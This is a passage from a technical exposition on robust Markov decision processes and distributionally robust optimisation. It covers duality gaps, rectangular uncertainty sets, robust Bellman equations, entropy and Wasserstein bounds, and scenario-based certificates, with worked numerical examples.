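Under the fair initial toss, a₁ leads to G with probability ½ on the first visit and with probability 0 or 1 afterwards, depending on what happened on the first visit. Because this probability depends on the history, the toss is not a transition kernel on the three states s₀, G and B. An algorithm that searches only for a worst-case kernel will therefore never find this least favourable measure.

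As in matching pennies, some best responses to the least favourable measure are exploitable. For example, an agent that always starts with a₁ and then learns is also optimal against the fair toss, but it earns only 3.837 if p = 0.

The appropriate kind of mixing depends on whether the unknown quantity stays fixed. If an adversary could change p after the first visit, the learner would keep taking what is now the wrong action and would earn only 0.45, while the even mixture would still earn 2.368.

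### A test for sets that the adversary chooses state by state

Grand-Clément gives an exact criterion for when stationary policies have no duality gap. Let 𝒫 be a compact set of kernels from which the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state, and let R(π, P) be the return of policy π under kernel P. The robust and dual values over stationary policies are equal if and only if

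$$\min_{P\in\mathrm{conv}\,\mathcal{P}}\ \max_\pi R(\pi,P) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \max_\pi R(\pi,P).$$

In other words, an adversary who moves first must gain nothing from averaged kernels.

The proof starts by fixing a stationary policy. The adversary then faces a decision problem in which it chooses the transition probabilities at each state to minimise the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. That sum is linear in the probabilities, so averaging kernels cannot lower its minimum, even though the total return is generally not linear in the kernel. The robust value over stationary policies is therefore the same for 𝒫 and its convex hull.

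Next, Grand-Clément shows that the robust and dual values are equal over the hull, because it is compact and convex and still lets the adversary choose state by state. Putting the two steps together gives

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P) = \min_{P\in\mathrm{conv}\,\mathcal{P}}\max_\pi R(\pi,P)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\max_\pi R(\pi,P),$$

and there is no gap exactly when the inequality is an equality.

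In the two-kernel example, the dual value is 2.368 over the hull and 4.737 over the original pair, so the pair fails the test. If the designer adds p = ½ as a third candidate, the set passes, although it has only three members. To pass, a set needs only to contain a kernel as damaging as the worst one in its hull.

If a set passes the test, the agent cannot improve its guarantee by learning. For any single known kernel, some stationary policy is optimal, so a history-dependent policy cannot guarantee more than the dual value. Without a gap, a stationary policy already guarantees that much. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this implication, for compact sets in general, to prove that stationary policies are optimal. It follows that if memory improves an agent's guarantee, the stationary problem must have a duality gap. But a gap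 can exist even when memory does not help. If the two-kernel example ended after the first reward, memory would be useless, but the robust value would be 0.45 and the dual value 0.9.

A set can also fail the test even though agents with a memory face no gap. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent has to find the action that ends a task. Under the first kernel, a₁ ends it with a return of 1. Under the second, a₂ ends it with a return of 4. The wrong action only wastes a step, and the discount factor is ½. The best stationary policy chooses a₁ with probability 0.869 and guarantees 0.930. An agent that tries a₁ and then a₂ earns 1 under the first kernel and 2 under the second, so it guarantees 1. The dual value is also 1, because an adversary who commits first does best with the first kernel, where no agent can earn more than 1. The first kernel is therefore least favourable in the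 full sense, even though the pair of kernels isn't convex.

Convexity is unnecessary when the adversary can choose separately for each action in each state. Suppose the adversary in the two-kernel example could choose independently where a₁ and a₂ lead. It would send both to B, and the agent would earn nothing, whoever moved first. More generally, this adversary can pick the most damaging transition for every action in advance, so it gains nothing from seeing the policy. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) assumes convexity when it derives a saddle point for sets of this kind. Grand-Clément's proof requires only compactness, so the saddle point also exists when each state-action pair has only finitely many possible transitions.

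### Finite lists of models

For a finite list of models, mixing path laws always closes the gap if the agent may use any randomised policy with memory. This is because each policy has a vector of returns, one for each model, and Grand-Clément proves that the set of these vectors is compact and convex.

The set of achievable return vectors is convex because a single policy with memory can produce the same distribution of paths as an agent that tosses a private coin to choose between two policies. At each step, this combined policy averages the two policies' action probabilities, giving more weight to the policy that was more likely to have chosen the actions taken so far. These weights don't depend on the transition probabilities, so the same combined policy works under every model. A minimax theorem then applies to the return vectors on one side and the prior probabilities of the models on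 the other.

Even with the theorem, the solution can be hard to find. Grand-Clément reports that with only two kernels, finding the policy with the best average return under equal odds is NP-hard in general, and so is finding the one with the best worst-case return, which means no polynomial-time algorithm is known for either problem. A best stationary policy is often much easier to compute. If the adversary chooses state by state, the calculation is the same as for the convex hull, and standard dynamic programming works. A designer may therefore have to choose between a guarantee of 2.368 that is easy to compute and one of 4.287 that requires a search over policies with memory. The example is small enough to solve by hand, but longer lists of larger models may not be.

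The gap also depends on what the agent can observe. Grand-Clément considers an agent with a single state and two actions, one of which pays 1 each time while the other pays nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. At a discount factor of 0.9, choosing each at random with equal probability guarantees an expected total of 5, while an agent told the answer earns 10. If the agent sees each reward as it arrives, one try is enough to find the right action, and the guarantee rises to 9.5. If it never sees the rewards, as when they represent harm that only becomes known much later, memory doesn't help and the best guarantee is still 5. The gap is therefore 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second, even though the list of reward functions is the same.

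### Discrete attacks

An attacker on a classifier often has a discrete set of possible changes, such as synonyms to substitute for a word or stickers to put on a road sign. This set is not convex, but the attacker can choose from it at random, and the distributions of inputs it can then produce form a convex set. By the convex-hull argument, choosing at random does not raise the worst-case expected loss of a fixed classifier.

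Averaging the attacks themselves is different, because the average may not be a permitted attack. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and the midpoint between two words' representations may not correspond to any word. The loss at that midpoint can be higher than at either word. In a simple one-dimensional example, the attacker can shift an input only by −1 or 1, and the loss is 1 − δ² for a shift of δ. Both permitted shifts give a loss of 0, while their average, a shift of 0, gives a loss of 1.

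Some attacks and defences search a continuous region because gradients are easier to use there. If the region contains every permitted attack, the true maximum loss over it is an upper bound on the loss the discrete attacker can cause. But the bound can be loose, and training a classifier against the whole region may reduce its accuracy for the sake of resisting inputs that nobody can produce.

### Simulators and generators

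A simulator turns a few parameters, such as the mass and friction of an object, into a law for whole trajectories. The designer may let each parameter take any value in an interval, which makes the set of parameters convex, but the corresponding set of path laws usually isn't. An equal mixture of the laws for the lowest and highest friction amounts to a coin toss between the two, and an object with average friction doesn't move that way. The two-kernel example is a simulator of this kind, with p as the parameter that ranges over an interval.

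The learner would appear to guarantee 4.287 if a designer tested it only at p = 0 and p = 1, but it earns 2.368 at p = ½. A policy with memory can perform well at every corner of the parameter range and still have its worst case in the middle. Testing stationary policies only at the extremes is safer if the adversary chooses its transitions state by state and the range of transitions at each state is the convex hull of those extremes. A single friction coefficient that affects every state does not meet these conditions.

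Engineers who train robots in simulation often draw the simulation's parameters at random, a practice known as domain randomisation. If they draw the parameters once per episode, they mix path laws, and the policy can still learn about the parameters during the episode. If they redraw them at every step, they mix kernels, and training does not reward the policy for identifying the true parameters, even if these stay constant in the real robot.

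*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) studies ambiguity sets built by mixing kernels. The adversary chooses state by state from a set inside the convex hull of several unknown kernels, and the learner can only draw samples from these kernels, as it might from several simulators. The paper's method finds a policy within ε of the robust optimum with a sample count that grows roughly as 1/ε². A drawback is that such a set can include worlds that switch between simulators at every step. If the two kernels above generated the set and the adversary could use their whole hull, the best guarantee would be 2.368, even if the designer knew that one simulator was right throughout. The paper leaves sets that depend nonlinearly on the generating kernels to future work.

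The same difficulty is greater when a neural network generates whole environments. Suppose the network turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a maze. Averaging two codes produces a third maze, which may be harder than both or have no exit, so allowing all averages can change the robust value. If the adversary instead chooses a probability distribution over codes and draws one maze per episode, its set of path laws is convex. For a fixed policy, the worst case is then the same as if the adversary picked the single hardest maze the network can produce.

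## What happens when the adversary's choices are tied across states or over time?

If a single friction coefficient governs a robot's motion in every state and at every step, an adversary who picks it cannot choose a new value for each state or step. Such ties restrict the adversary, so they never lower the controller's guarantee. But they can cause the dynamic programming principle to fail, and that principle is what lets a designer solve a many-step problem one step at a time through a Bellman equation.

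### Rectangular sets

A set 𝒫 of transition kernels is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of sets 𝒫ₛ, one for each state. The adversary's choice in one state then does not restrict its choices in other states. An sa-rectangular set is a product over state-action pairs, so the adversary also chooses separately for each action.

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. An s-rectangular adversary can make the distribution of demand depend on the current stock, but not on the order. An sa-rectangular adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one.

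Suppose the shop orders one unit or none. A unit earns 1 if a customer comes and loses 1 if nobody does. With no unit in stock, the shop loses 1 if a customer comes. If the adversary must set a single probability of a customer, the shop can order a unit with probability 1/3, and its expected loss is then 1/3 whatever probability the adversary sets. An sa-rectangular adversary can set one probability for when the shop orders a unit and another for when it doesn't, so in effect it sees the action before it chooses, and the shop loses 1 either way.

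### The robust Bellman equation

Let r(s, a, s′) be the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a, and let γ be the discount factor. With φ for the action probabilities in state s, the robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s)=\max_{\phi}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a\phi(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

If two guesses for v differ by at most ε, the right-hand sides differ by at most γε, so repeated substitution converges to a single solution, v\*.

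Sion's theorem cannot be applied to the discounted return R(π, P) to show that v\* is both the robust value and the dual value. The theorem needs the policies that earn at least a given amount to form a convex set, and they do not always. Suppose an agent can leave at once and earn 1, or go on to a second state where one action earns 1 after discounting and the other earns nothing. A policy that leaves at once, and would choose wrongly in the second state, earns 1. So does a policy that goes on and chooses correctly. The policy halfway between them leaves with probability ½ and otherwise chooses correctly half the time, so it earns only 0.75. Reversing the signs of the rewards and letting the adversary control the two probabilities breaks the matching condition on the adversary's side.

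Within a single state the difficulty disappears. For a fixed v, the sum in the Bellman equation is linear in φ and linear in Pₛ. If 𝒫ₛ is convex and compact, Sion's theorem gives a saddle point for that state, φ\*ₛ and P\*ₛ. The proof by Wang and colleagues combines these choices into a policy π\* and a kernel P\*:

- If the controller plays π\*, the expected reward plus the discounted v\* of the next state is at least v\*(s), whatever transitions the adversary picks. Applying this inequality at every step shows that π\* guarantees v\*.
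- If the adversary plays P\*, no action raises that sum above v\*(s), so no policy earns more than v\*, even with a memory.

The two values are therefore equal from every starting state. The second step uses rectangularity to ensure that P\*, assembled state by state, belongs to 𝒫.

Grand-Clément gives an example with γ = ½ in which an agent tries to finish a task. Action a₁ succeeds with probability p and pays 1 when it does. Action a₂ succeeds with probability 1 − p and pays 2. A failed attempt pays nothing and leaves the agent where it was, and the adversary may choose any p from 0 to 1. If the agent chooses a₁ with probability x, the Bellman equation requires it to do equally well against p = 1 and p = 0:

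$$v = x+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)v = 2(1-x)+\tfrac{1}{2}xv.$$

The solution is x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732 and v ≈ 0.845, and the adversary's best p is also √3 − 1. This robust Markov decision process has no optimal policy with rational probabilities, whereas an ordinary one with rational inputs always does, because linear programming can solve it.

For an sa-rectangular set, the minimum splits into a separate minimum for each action, and the equation becomes

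$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P_{sa}\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}P_{sa}(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

As in the previous section, the adversary can commit to the worst transition for every action in advance, so duality holds without convexity. The controller doesn't need to randomise either.

### When one player remembers more than the other

The proof above also covers an adversary who changes the kernel over time. Wang and colleagues classify what happens when the players have different kinds of memory. A history-dependent player uses the whole past, a Markov player uses only the current state and time, and a time-homogeneous player uses only the current state, so a time-homogeneous adversary picks one kernel and keeps it forever.

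There are nine pairings of players, and Wang and colleagues examine each in four settings: sa-rectangular sets, convex s-rectangular sets with a randomised controller, non-convex s-rectangular sets with a randomised controller, and s-rectangular sets with a deterministic controller. The dynamic programming principle holds if v\* gives the robust value from every starting distribution. It fails in five of the 36 cases. With sa-rectangular sets it always holds, and the results for s-rectangular sets are:

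| Controller | Adversary | Randomised, convex set | Randomised, non-convex set | Deterministic, convex or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | Markov | holds | holds | fails |
| History-dependent | Time-homogeneous | holds | fails | fails |
| Markov | Time-homogeneous | holds | fails | fails |
| Other six pairings | | holds | holds | holds |

All the failures occur when the controller can use more information than the adversary. The controller can always guarantee v\*, since the first step of the proof does not require convexity. If the adversary's choices can depend on everything that the controller's choices depend on, the adversary can respond to each set of action probabilities with the transitions that are worst for the controller, which prevents the controller from getting more than v\*.

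A Markov adversary can also limit the return to v\* against a randomised controller who remembers more. The adversary doesn't know the history, but it knows the policy, so it can work out the controller's average action probabilities for each state and date. A randomised controller could have used those averages directly, so the worst response to them limits the return to v\*. The argument fails for a deterministic controller because averaging its actions over histories can give a randomised action, which it can't use.

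Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the controller's ability to learn about the adversary by experimenting. The clearest case is the two-kernel example in the previous section, where an agent with memory guarantees 4.287, while the Bellman equation gives 2.368.

Even a Markov controller can learn something. In another of their examples, an agent in state I wants to reach state B, which pays 0.6 at every step forever, a total of 3 at γ = 0.8. State C is a dead end that pays nothing. The adversary chooses between two kernels:

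| Action in I | First kernel | Second kernel |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | stays in I | B or C, equally likely |
| a₂ | I or B, equally likely | I or C, equally likely |

The Bellman equation gives a value of 1 at I, which the agent can guarantee by always choosing a₁ with probability ¾. But it earns more if it chooses a₁ at the first step, a₂ at the second, and then switches to that mixture: 1.28 under the first kernel and 1.2 under the second. (Wang and colleagues give 1.44 instead of 1.28, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) After a₁, only the first kernel leaves the agent in I, so an agent still there at the second step must be facing the first kernel, under which a₂ is the better action.

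Some of the failures with deterministic controllers arise because the date or the history can substitute for randomization, rather than because the controller learns about the adversary. In the example for those cases, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to −1, and the adversary may set any odds for which is which. With γ = 0.9 and the first reward at the third step, a controller that always takes the same action can lose 3.837. One that alternates between the actions loses at most 0.403 against a fixed kernel, without using any observation of the adversary. A Markov adversary could anticipate the alternation. But the agent starts by passing through one of two equally likely states, and if it remembers which one, it can always take a₁ after the first and a₂ after the second. Its expected return is then 0 against every Markov adversary.

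A designer's choice of adversary depends on what may differ in deployment. Wang and colleagues recommend a time-homogeneous adversary if the real system is a Markov decision process with unknown but constant transition probabilities. A history-dependent adversary is more suitable if hidden variables affect the real system, because its transitions can then appear to depend on the past.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy for playing against a time-homogeneous adversary with a non-convex set. The policy first explores every state and action, then estimates the kernel and acts on the estimate. If every kernel in the set allows the agent to get from any state to any other, the policy's shortfall from the robust value, multiplied by 1 − γ, tends to zero as γ approaches 1. Wang and Si (2025) study long-run average rewards in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes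 with a Constant Gain*. Under similar conditions on both players, they show that a controller with memory achieves the value of the Bellman equation with the maximum and minimum exchanged. In the two-kernel example, that value is ½ per step, compared with ¼ for the best stationary policy. The first uninformed guess does not affect the long-run average, so the duality gap disappears when the controller has memory.

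### One parameter in two states

Ties between states cause a different problem. The best action in one state can depend on how likely the agent was to start in another. Grand-Clément gives an example with a single decision. The adversary picks one p between 0 and 1 that applies in both states. In state A, the best action earns 1 − p on average. In state B, the agent can pass and earn nothing, or bet and earn 2p − 1 on average.

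If the agent is sure to start in B, it should pass, since betting could lose 1. If a fair coin decides where it starts, passing in B guarantees nothing, because p = 1 makes A worthless. Betting with probability ½ in B gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)=\tfrac{1}{4}$$

for every p. The bet insures the agent against the value of p that hurts it in A. No policy is optimal from both starting distributions, and a memory doesn't help because there is only one decision. A Bellman equation cannot produce the bet, since it looks only at what can happen after the current state.

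The robust and dual values are still equal in this example, because from the even start, an adversary who moves first can do no better than p = ½, which also gives ¼. But with more than one step, ties between states can create a duality gap even if the set of kernels is convex.

Suppose a robot chooses between two routes and earns 1 if it gets through. Either route allows two attempts, made in different states, and one success is enough. Each attempt fails with probability p on the first route and 1 − p on the second. If the adversary moves second, the robot's best policy is to pick a route by tossing a fair coin, which guarantees an expected return of ½. If the adversary moves first, its best choice is p = ½, and the robot then gets through with probability ¾ on either route. The gap of ¼ arises because the probability of failing twice is p² on the first route and (1 − p)² on the second,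 so the expected return isn't linear in p. If the adversary could toss a coin once to choose between p = 0 and p = 1, it could hold the robot to ½ even when moving first.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

With an s-rectangular set, as in the previous section, finding the worst case for a fixed stationary policy is an ordinary Markov decision problem for the adversary. Tying the adversary's choices across states can make the same task NP-hard, even if the set is a convex polytope.

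Grand-Clément shows this with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a closed route along the arrows of a graph can visit each of its n points exactly once. Each point becomes a state, and the agent has no choices. It starts in state s₀ and earns 1 whenever it is there. The adversary picks transition probabilities along the arrows, but its choices in different states are tied together because the probabilities of entering each state must also sum to 1.

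The adversary wants to keep the agent away from s₀ for as long as possible. Let τ be the number of steps the agent takes to return. The total return is 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]). Under the constraint, the agent spends equal time, in the long run, in all the states that it keeps visiting, so the average of τ is at most n. Since γ^τ is a convex function of τ,

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\ \ge\ \gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}\ \ge\ \gamma^n,$$

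and the return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can reach this bound only if the agent always takes exactly n steps to return, which is possible exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Computing the worst case would therefore solve the cycle problem. With four states and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.908. If the arrows only connect the states in two separate pairs, the agent returns every second step and earns 5.263.

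### Enlarging the set until it is rectangular

A designer can restore the Bellman equation by dropping the ties, which replaces the set with the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The resulting guarantee remains valid for the original set but may be much lower:

| Example | Guarantee with the ties | Guarantee after enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or bet, even start | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two routes | 0.5 | 0 |
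| Four states, all connected, γ = 0.9 | 2.908 | 1 |

In the last example, the enlarged set lets the adversary send the agent away from s₀ and never let it return.

No weaker condition can replace rectangularity in general. Grand-Clément proves that if the dynamic programming principle holds over the convex hull of a compact set for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, then that hull must be s-rectangular. For a particular choice of rewards, the principle may still hold over a set that ties the adversary's choices together.

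In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues argue that enlargement is too conservative because it adds so much volume. A ball fills 79 per cent of the smallest square around it in two dimensions, but only about 0.25 per cent of the smallest cube around it in ten dimensions. The corners of the cube represent large errors in every state at once, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely.

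Enlarging the set does less harm than the increase in volume suggests, however, because the adversary uses only one kernel. For small errors, the return is roughly linear in the kernel. If the original set limits the sum of squared errors over n states, the largest loss over the enlarged set is then at most √n times the largest loss over the original. With 100 states the factor is at most 10, which is still large, but it doesn't grow exponentially with n. Errors in every state at once also aren't always unlikely, since a single wrong friction coefficient would produce them.

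### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, keep some ties between states by building all transitions from a few shared distributions. Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states, and the transition from s under action a is

$$P_{sa}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w_i,$$

where the weights u are known, non-negative and sum to 1. The adversary chooses each factor separately from its own set 𝒲ᵢ, but every state that uses a factor must use the same version of it. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that the two values are equal, that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and that value iteration finds it.

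In their model the reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state, so the equation to solve is

$$v(s)=\max_a\left\{r_{sa}+\gamma\sum_i u^i_{sa}\min_{w_i\in\mathcal{W}_i}w_i\cdot v\right\}.$$

The worst version of each factor is the one that gives the lowest average v, and it is the same for every state. The ties therefore never keep the adversary from its best choice. Dropping them, so that each state-action pair could use its own version of every factor, would leave the worst case of every stationary policy unchanged.

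This limits how much shared factors can reduce conservatism. In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that their robust policy outperformed one computed for an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the estimated kernel. By the argument above, this advantage must come from the transitions that the factors allow out of each state, because the ties between states add nothing. Kumar and colleagues cite a related result that such sets are either equivalent to s-rectangular ones or intractable. If rewards also depend on the next state, as in the betting example, the worst version of a shared factor can differ from state to state, and the equation no longer applies.

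### One error budget for all states

Kumar and colleagues study sets whose ties do restrict the adversary. Each set contains every kernel P whose distance from a reference kernel P̂ is at most β, measured by an L_p norm over all entries together. The adversary can concentrate the deviation in one state or spread it over many.

Such a ball is a union of sa-rectangular sets, one for each way b of dividing the budget among the state-action pairs. For a given division, the worst kernel has the simple form P̂ − bkᵀ, where the vector k describes how the adversary shifts probability among next states. Substituting this form gives the worst-case return of a fixed policy:

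$$J-\gamma\,\max_{b,k}\ \frac{\langle k,v\rangle\,\langle d,b\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

Here J, v and d are the policy's return, values and discounted state visits under P̂, and the products involving b average b over the policy's actions. The adversary gains most by using its budget in states the policy visits often and moving probability away from valuable next states. The denominator corrects for how these changes alter later visits, and v_b is the value function if b were the reward.

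Kumar and colleagues use the formula to evaluate policies and report much better results than a brute-force search. They also argue that an earlier proof of NP-hardness does not apply to these balls, because it relies on sets with many linear constraints. Evaluation may still be hard, since b and k multiply each other and the maximisation is generally not concave. The radius β must also be small enough that no probability becomes negative. If P̂ gives some transitions zero probability, no positive β is small enough unless the set excludes those transitions too. Enforcing non-negative probabilities directly would bring back many linear constraints.

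The dual formulation concerns the adversary's problem against one fixed policy. It doesn't establish that the controller and the adversary can swap the order of their moves without changing the game's value, so a policy trained against such a ball may not be optimal for any single kernel in it.

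## What is guaranteed when the adversary's set is only partly known?

A robust policy's guarantee holds only if the true measure lies in the ambiguity set, and a designer rarely knows that it does. The designer may not know how large the set should be or which kinds of distortion it should include. The reference measure P may also give probability zero to something that can happen. An entropy penalty works well when the right size is unknown, but less well when the right kinds of distortion are unknown, and it offers no protection against outcomes to which P gives probability zero.

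### A guarantee for every measure

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the adversary's expected cost minus its entropy charge can never exceed θ ln E_P[exp(C/θ)]. Moving the charge to the other side gives, for every measure Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\ \le\ \theta\ln\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{C/\theta}\right]+\theta H(Q|P).$$

*Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy* (2019) proves this inequality and then minimizes its right-hand side over all θ. The inequality does not involve an ambiguity set.

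Suppose a failure costs 1 and has probability 0.01 under P but 0.1 under Q. At θ = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 ln(0.99 + 0.01e²) ≈ 0.031. The relative entropy is 0.1 ln 10 + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.144, which adds 0.072 after multiplying by θ. The bound is 0.103, just above the true expected cost of 0.1. If the failure probability under Q were 0.5, the bound would be 0.838, which is still valid but well above the true expected cost of 0.5.

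The policy affects only the first term, so the policy that solves the penalised game has the lowest bound of this form for every Q. The penalty also implies a set of measures, those whose relative entropy is no greater than that of the worst measure. At θ = 0.5, the worst measure for this policy has a relative entropy of 0.077 and a failure probability of 0.069, so no measure in the set gives the policy a failure probability above 0.069.

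### Choosing a size without knowing it

The designer still has to pick θ. One way is to name a tolerable cost instead. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) sets a target τ and looks for the policy with the smallest λ such that, for every Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\le\tau+\lambda H(Q|P).$$

By the same formula, this holds exactly when λ ln E_P[exp(C/λ)] is at most τ. In the failure example, a target of 0.031 gives λ ≈ 0.5. Setting a target is another way to choose a point on the same curve. This fits the view of Kurtz and van Parys in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) that, under typical convexity assumptions, satisficing models are robust models written in a different form.

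Kurtz and van Parys consider predictions from neural networks and similar models, which are usually accurate but have very large proven error bounds. A set built from the proven bound is too large to give a useful guarantee, and a smaller set may not contain the truth. For each possible set size, they define a decision's adversarial regret as the difference between its worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss that any decision could achieve. They then choose the decision that keeps this regret small across all sizes.

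The linear-quadratic example from the second section illustrates this, with the entropy penalty weight θ in place of the set size. Suppose the designer knows only that θ is at least 1.5. The ordinary gain of 1 has infinite penalised cost at θ = 1.5, while the robust gain of 1.732 costs 0.077 more than necessary if the model is exactly right. A gain of 1.5 costs at most about 0.042 more than the best achievable value at any θ in the range, so the designer can accept a small loss at both ends instead of having to know θ exactly.

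### Outcomes that the reference model rules out

If failure has probability zero under P, the exponential average in the failure example is exactly 1, so the first term of the bound is zero for every θ. But any Q under which failure can happen has infinite entropy relative to P, as Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) note in the list of divergences in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*. The bound is then infinite. The table keeps the failure probability under Q at 0.1 and varies the failure probability under P.

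| Failure probability under P | Relative entropy | Entropy bound at θ = 0.5 | Total-variation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.144 | 0.103 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.596 | 0.298 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.747 | 0.874 | 0.1 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.1 |

In the first three rows, a lower θ would bring the entropy bound down to exactly 0.1. No θ improves the bound in the last row. The penalised game also doesn't reward the controller for guarding against the failure, because causing it would give the adversary an infinite penalty. A policy can have a perfect score at every θ and still fail the first time something happens that the simulator could not produce. The same is true if P is a list of past observations, since it gives probability zero to everything not yet seen.

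The total-variation distance between two measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If costs lie between 0 and B, the expected cost under Q exceeds the one under P by at most B times this distance, which gives the last column. The distance stays finite even when P gives an event probability zero, but it doesn't depend on how far outcomes lie outside the range of P. Moving a tenth of the probability to a car position ten centimetres outside that range gives the same total-variation distance as moving it to one ten kilometres outside.

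The Wasserstein distance, a transport distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the expected loss under Q exceeds that under P by at most L times the Wasserstein distance, even when Q puts probability where P has none. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies this distance to a seller with a revenue target. It minimises the worst shortfall from the target per unit of distance between the true distribution of buyers' valuations and the reference distribution.

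The bound fails if the cost can jump, as at the edge of a road. It also weakens when the cost grows faster than distance. Kurtz and van Parys give the example of placing a hub to minimise customers' average squared distance from it. If the customers' region has a radius of 100 km, a Wasserstein radius of only 1 km raises the worst-case average to at least 50 square kilometres, even for the best hub location, and a larger region raises it further. The adversary can move 1 per cent of the customers 100 km, because the average move across all customers is then only 1 km.

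A designer can also improve the reference measure P by replacing it with a mixture that gives weight 0.01 to some broad distribution U. The relative entropy of any Q to the mixture is then at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 plus the relative entropy of Q to U. This helps only with failures that U covers, so someone still has to anticipate them.

Even where P is positive, relative entropy constrains rare events poorly. With a limit of 1, the probability of the one-in-a-million event considered earlier can still rise to about 9.5 per cent. Birrell and colleagues explain that relative entropy controls only the mean of the log-ratio of Q to P, while rare events depend on its higher moments. They build sets from Rényi divergences, which control those moments too. For instance, requiring the mean square of the density dQ/dP under P to be at most e again keeps the relative entropy at or below 1, but the event's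 probability cannot exceed 0.17 per cent. To choose such a set, a designer must know something about the tails, where Birrell and colleagues' own example, a record of 124 battery failure times, has very little data. The set also excludes everything that P rules out, as before.

### An adversary that searches only part of the set

In adversarial training, the adversary is usually a search procedure or a second neural network. It explores only a subset 𝒬₀ of 𝒬, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the true worst case. Measured robustness is therefore an optimistic estimate, and training increases this bias because the policy improves specifically against the attacks the adversary can find.

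A bound on the error needs some knowledge of what the subset leaves out. Suppose costs lie between 0 and B, and every measure in 𝒬 is within total-variation distance δ of some measure in 𝒬₀. Switching from a measure to its neighbour changes the expected cost by at most Bδ, so

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\ \le\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_0}\mathbb{E}_Q[C]+B\delta.$$

If the search falls short of the maximum over 𝒬₀, the bound must also include the shortfall. When the search is exact, a measured worst-case failure rate of 5 per cent and δ = 0.02 mean that the true worst-case rate is at most 7 per cent. A policy that minimises the measured worst case has a true worst case within Bδ of the best possible.

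It is hard to show that δ is small, because in systems that run over time, small errors at each step add up. If one transition probability differs by 0.001, the laws of 500-step paths can differ by 0.39. The learner in the two-kernel example is an extreme case, since tests at p = 0 and p = 1 leave the path law at p = ½ almost entirely uncovered.

For attacks on images, total variation is nearly useless. Two fixed perturbations that differ in a single pixel always produce different images, so the total variation distance between them is 1. A designer could instead test a grid of perturbations and rely on the loss changing slowly between grid points, but a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, so covering the cube of allowed perturbations with cubes half as wide would take 2³⁰⁷² cubes.

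The inequality is more useful for working back from failure rates to a minimum distance. If the training adversary makes a policy fail 5 per cent of the time and a new attacker from the same set makes it fail 40 per cent of the time, some measure in the set is at least 0.35 away from every measure in the first adversary's subset. Experiments with new attackers can therefore reveal poor coverage, but they can't confirm that coverage was good.

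### What random scenarios certify

Random sampling removes the need for a coverage argument but supports a weaker claim. Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025), in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, study games in which a random parameter determines the moves available to each player. They draw N values of the parameter, called scenarios, independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. Each player may use only moves that are available in all N scenarios. An algorithm then computes a solution, which consists of a move for the controller that minimises its worst case and the adversary's best reply.

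Their certificate concerns the probability that a fresh draw from the same distribution makes this pair of moves unavailable. Let k be the smallest number of scenarios that would have produced the same solution on their own. With probability at least 1 − β over the draws, the chance of a violation is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{\beta}{N\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{1/(N-k)}.$$

For N = 100, k = 2 and β = 0.01, the bound is about 0.165. The theorem does not require the cost or the sets of moves to be convex. In a numerical test with up to 100 scenarios, repeated 200 times for each number of scenarios, the observed violation rate never exceeded the bound.

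For convex sets of moves, Peng and colleagues also state a tighter bound for approximately stationary points, where neither player can gain much by a small change. Their argument seems incomplete. They show that the old point stays approximately stationary when new scenarios leave it available, but the general theorem they rely on requires the algorithm to return that point again.

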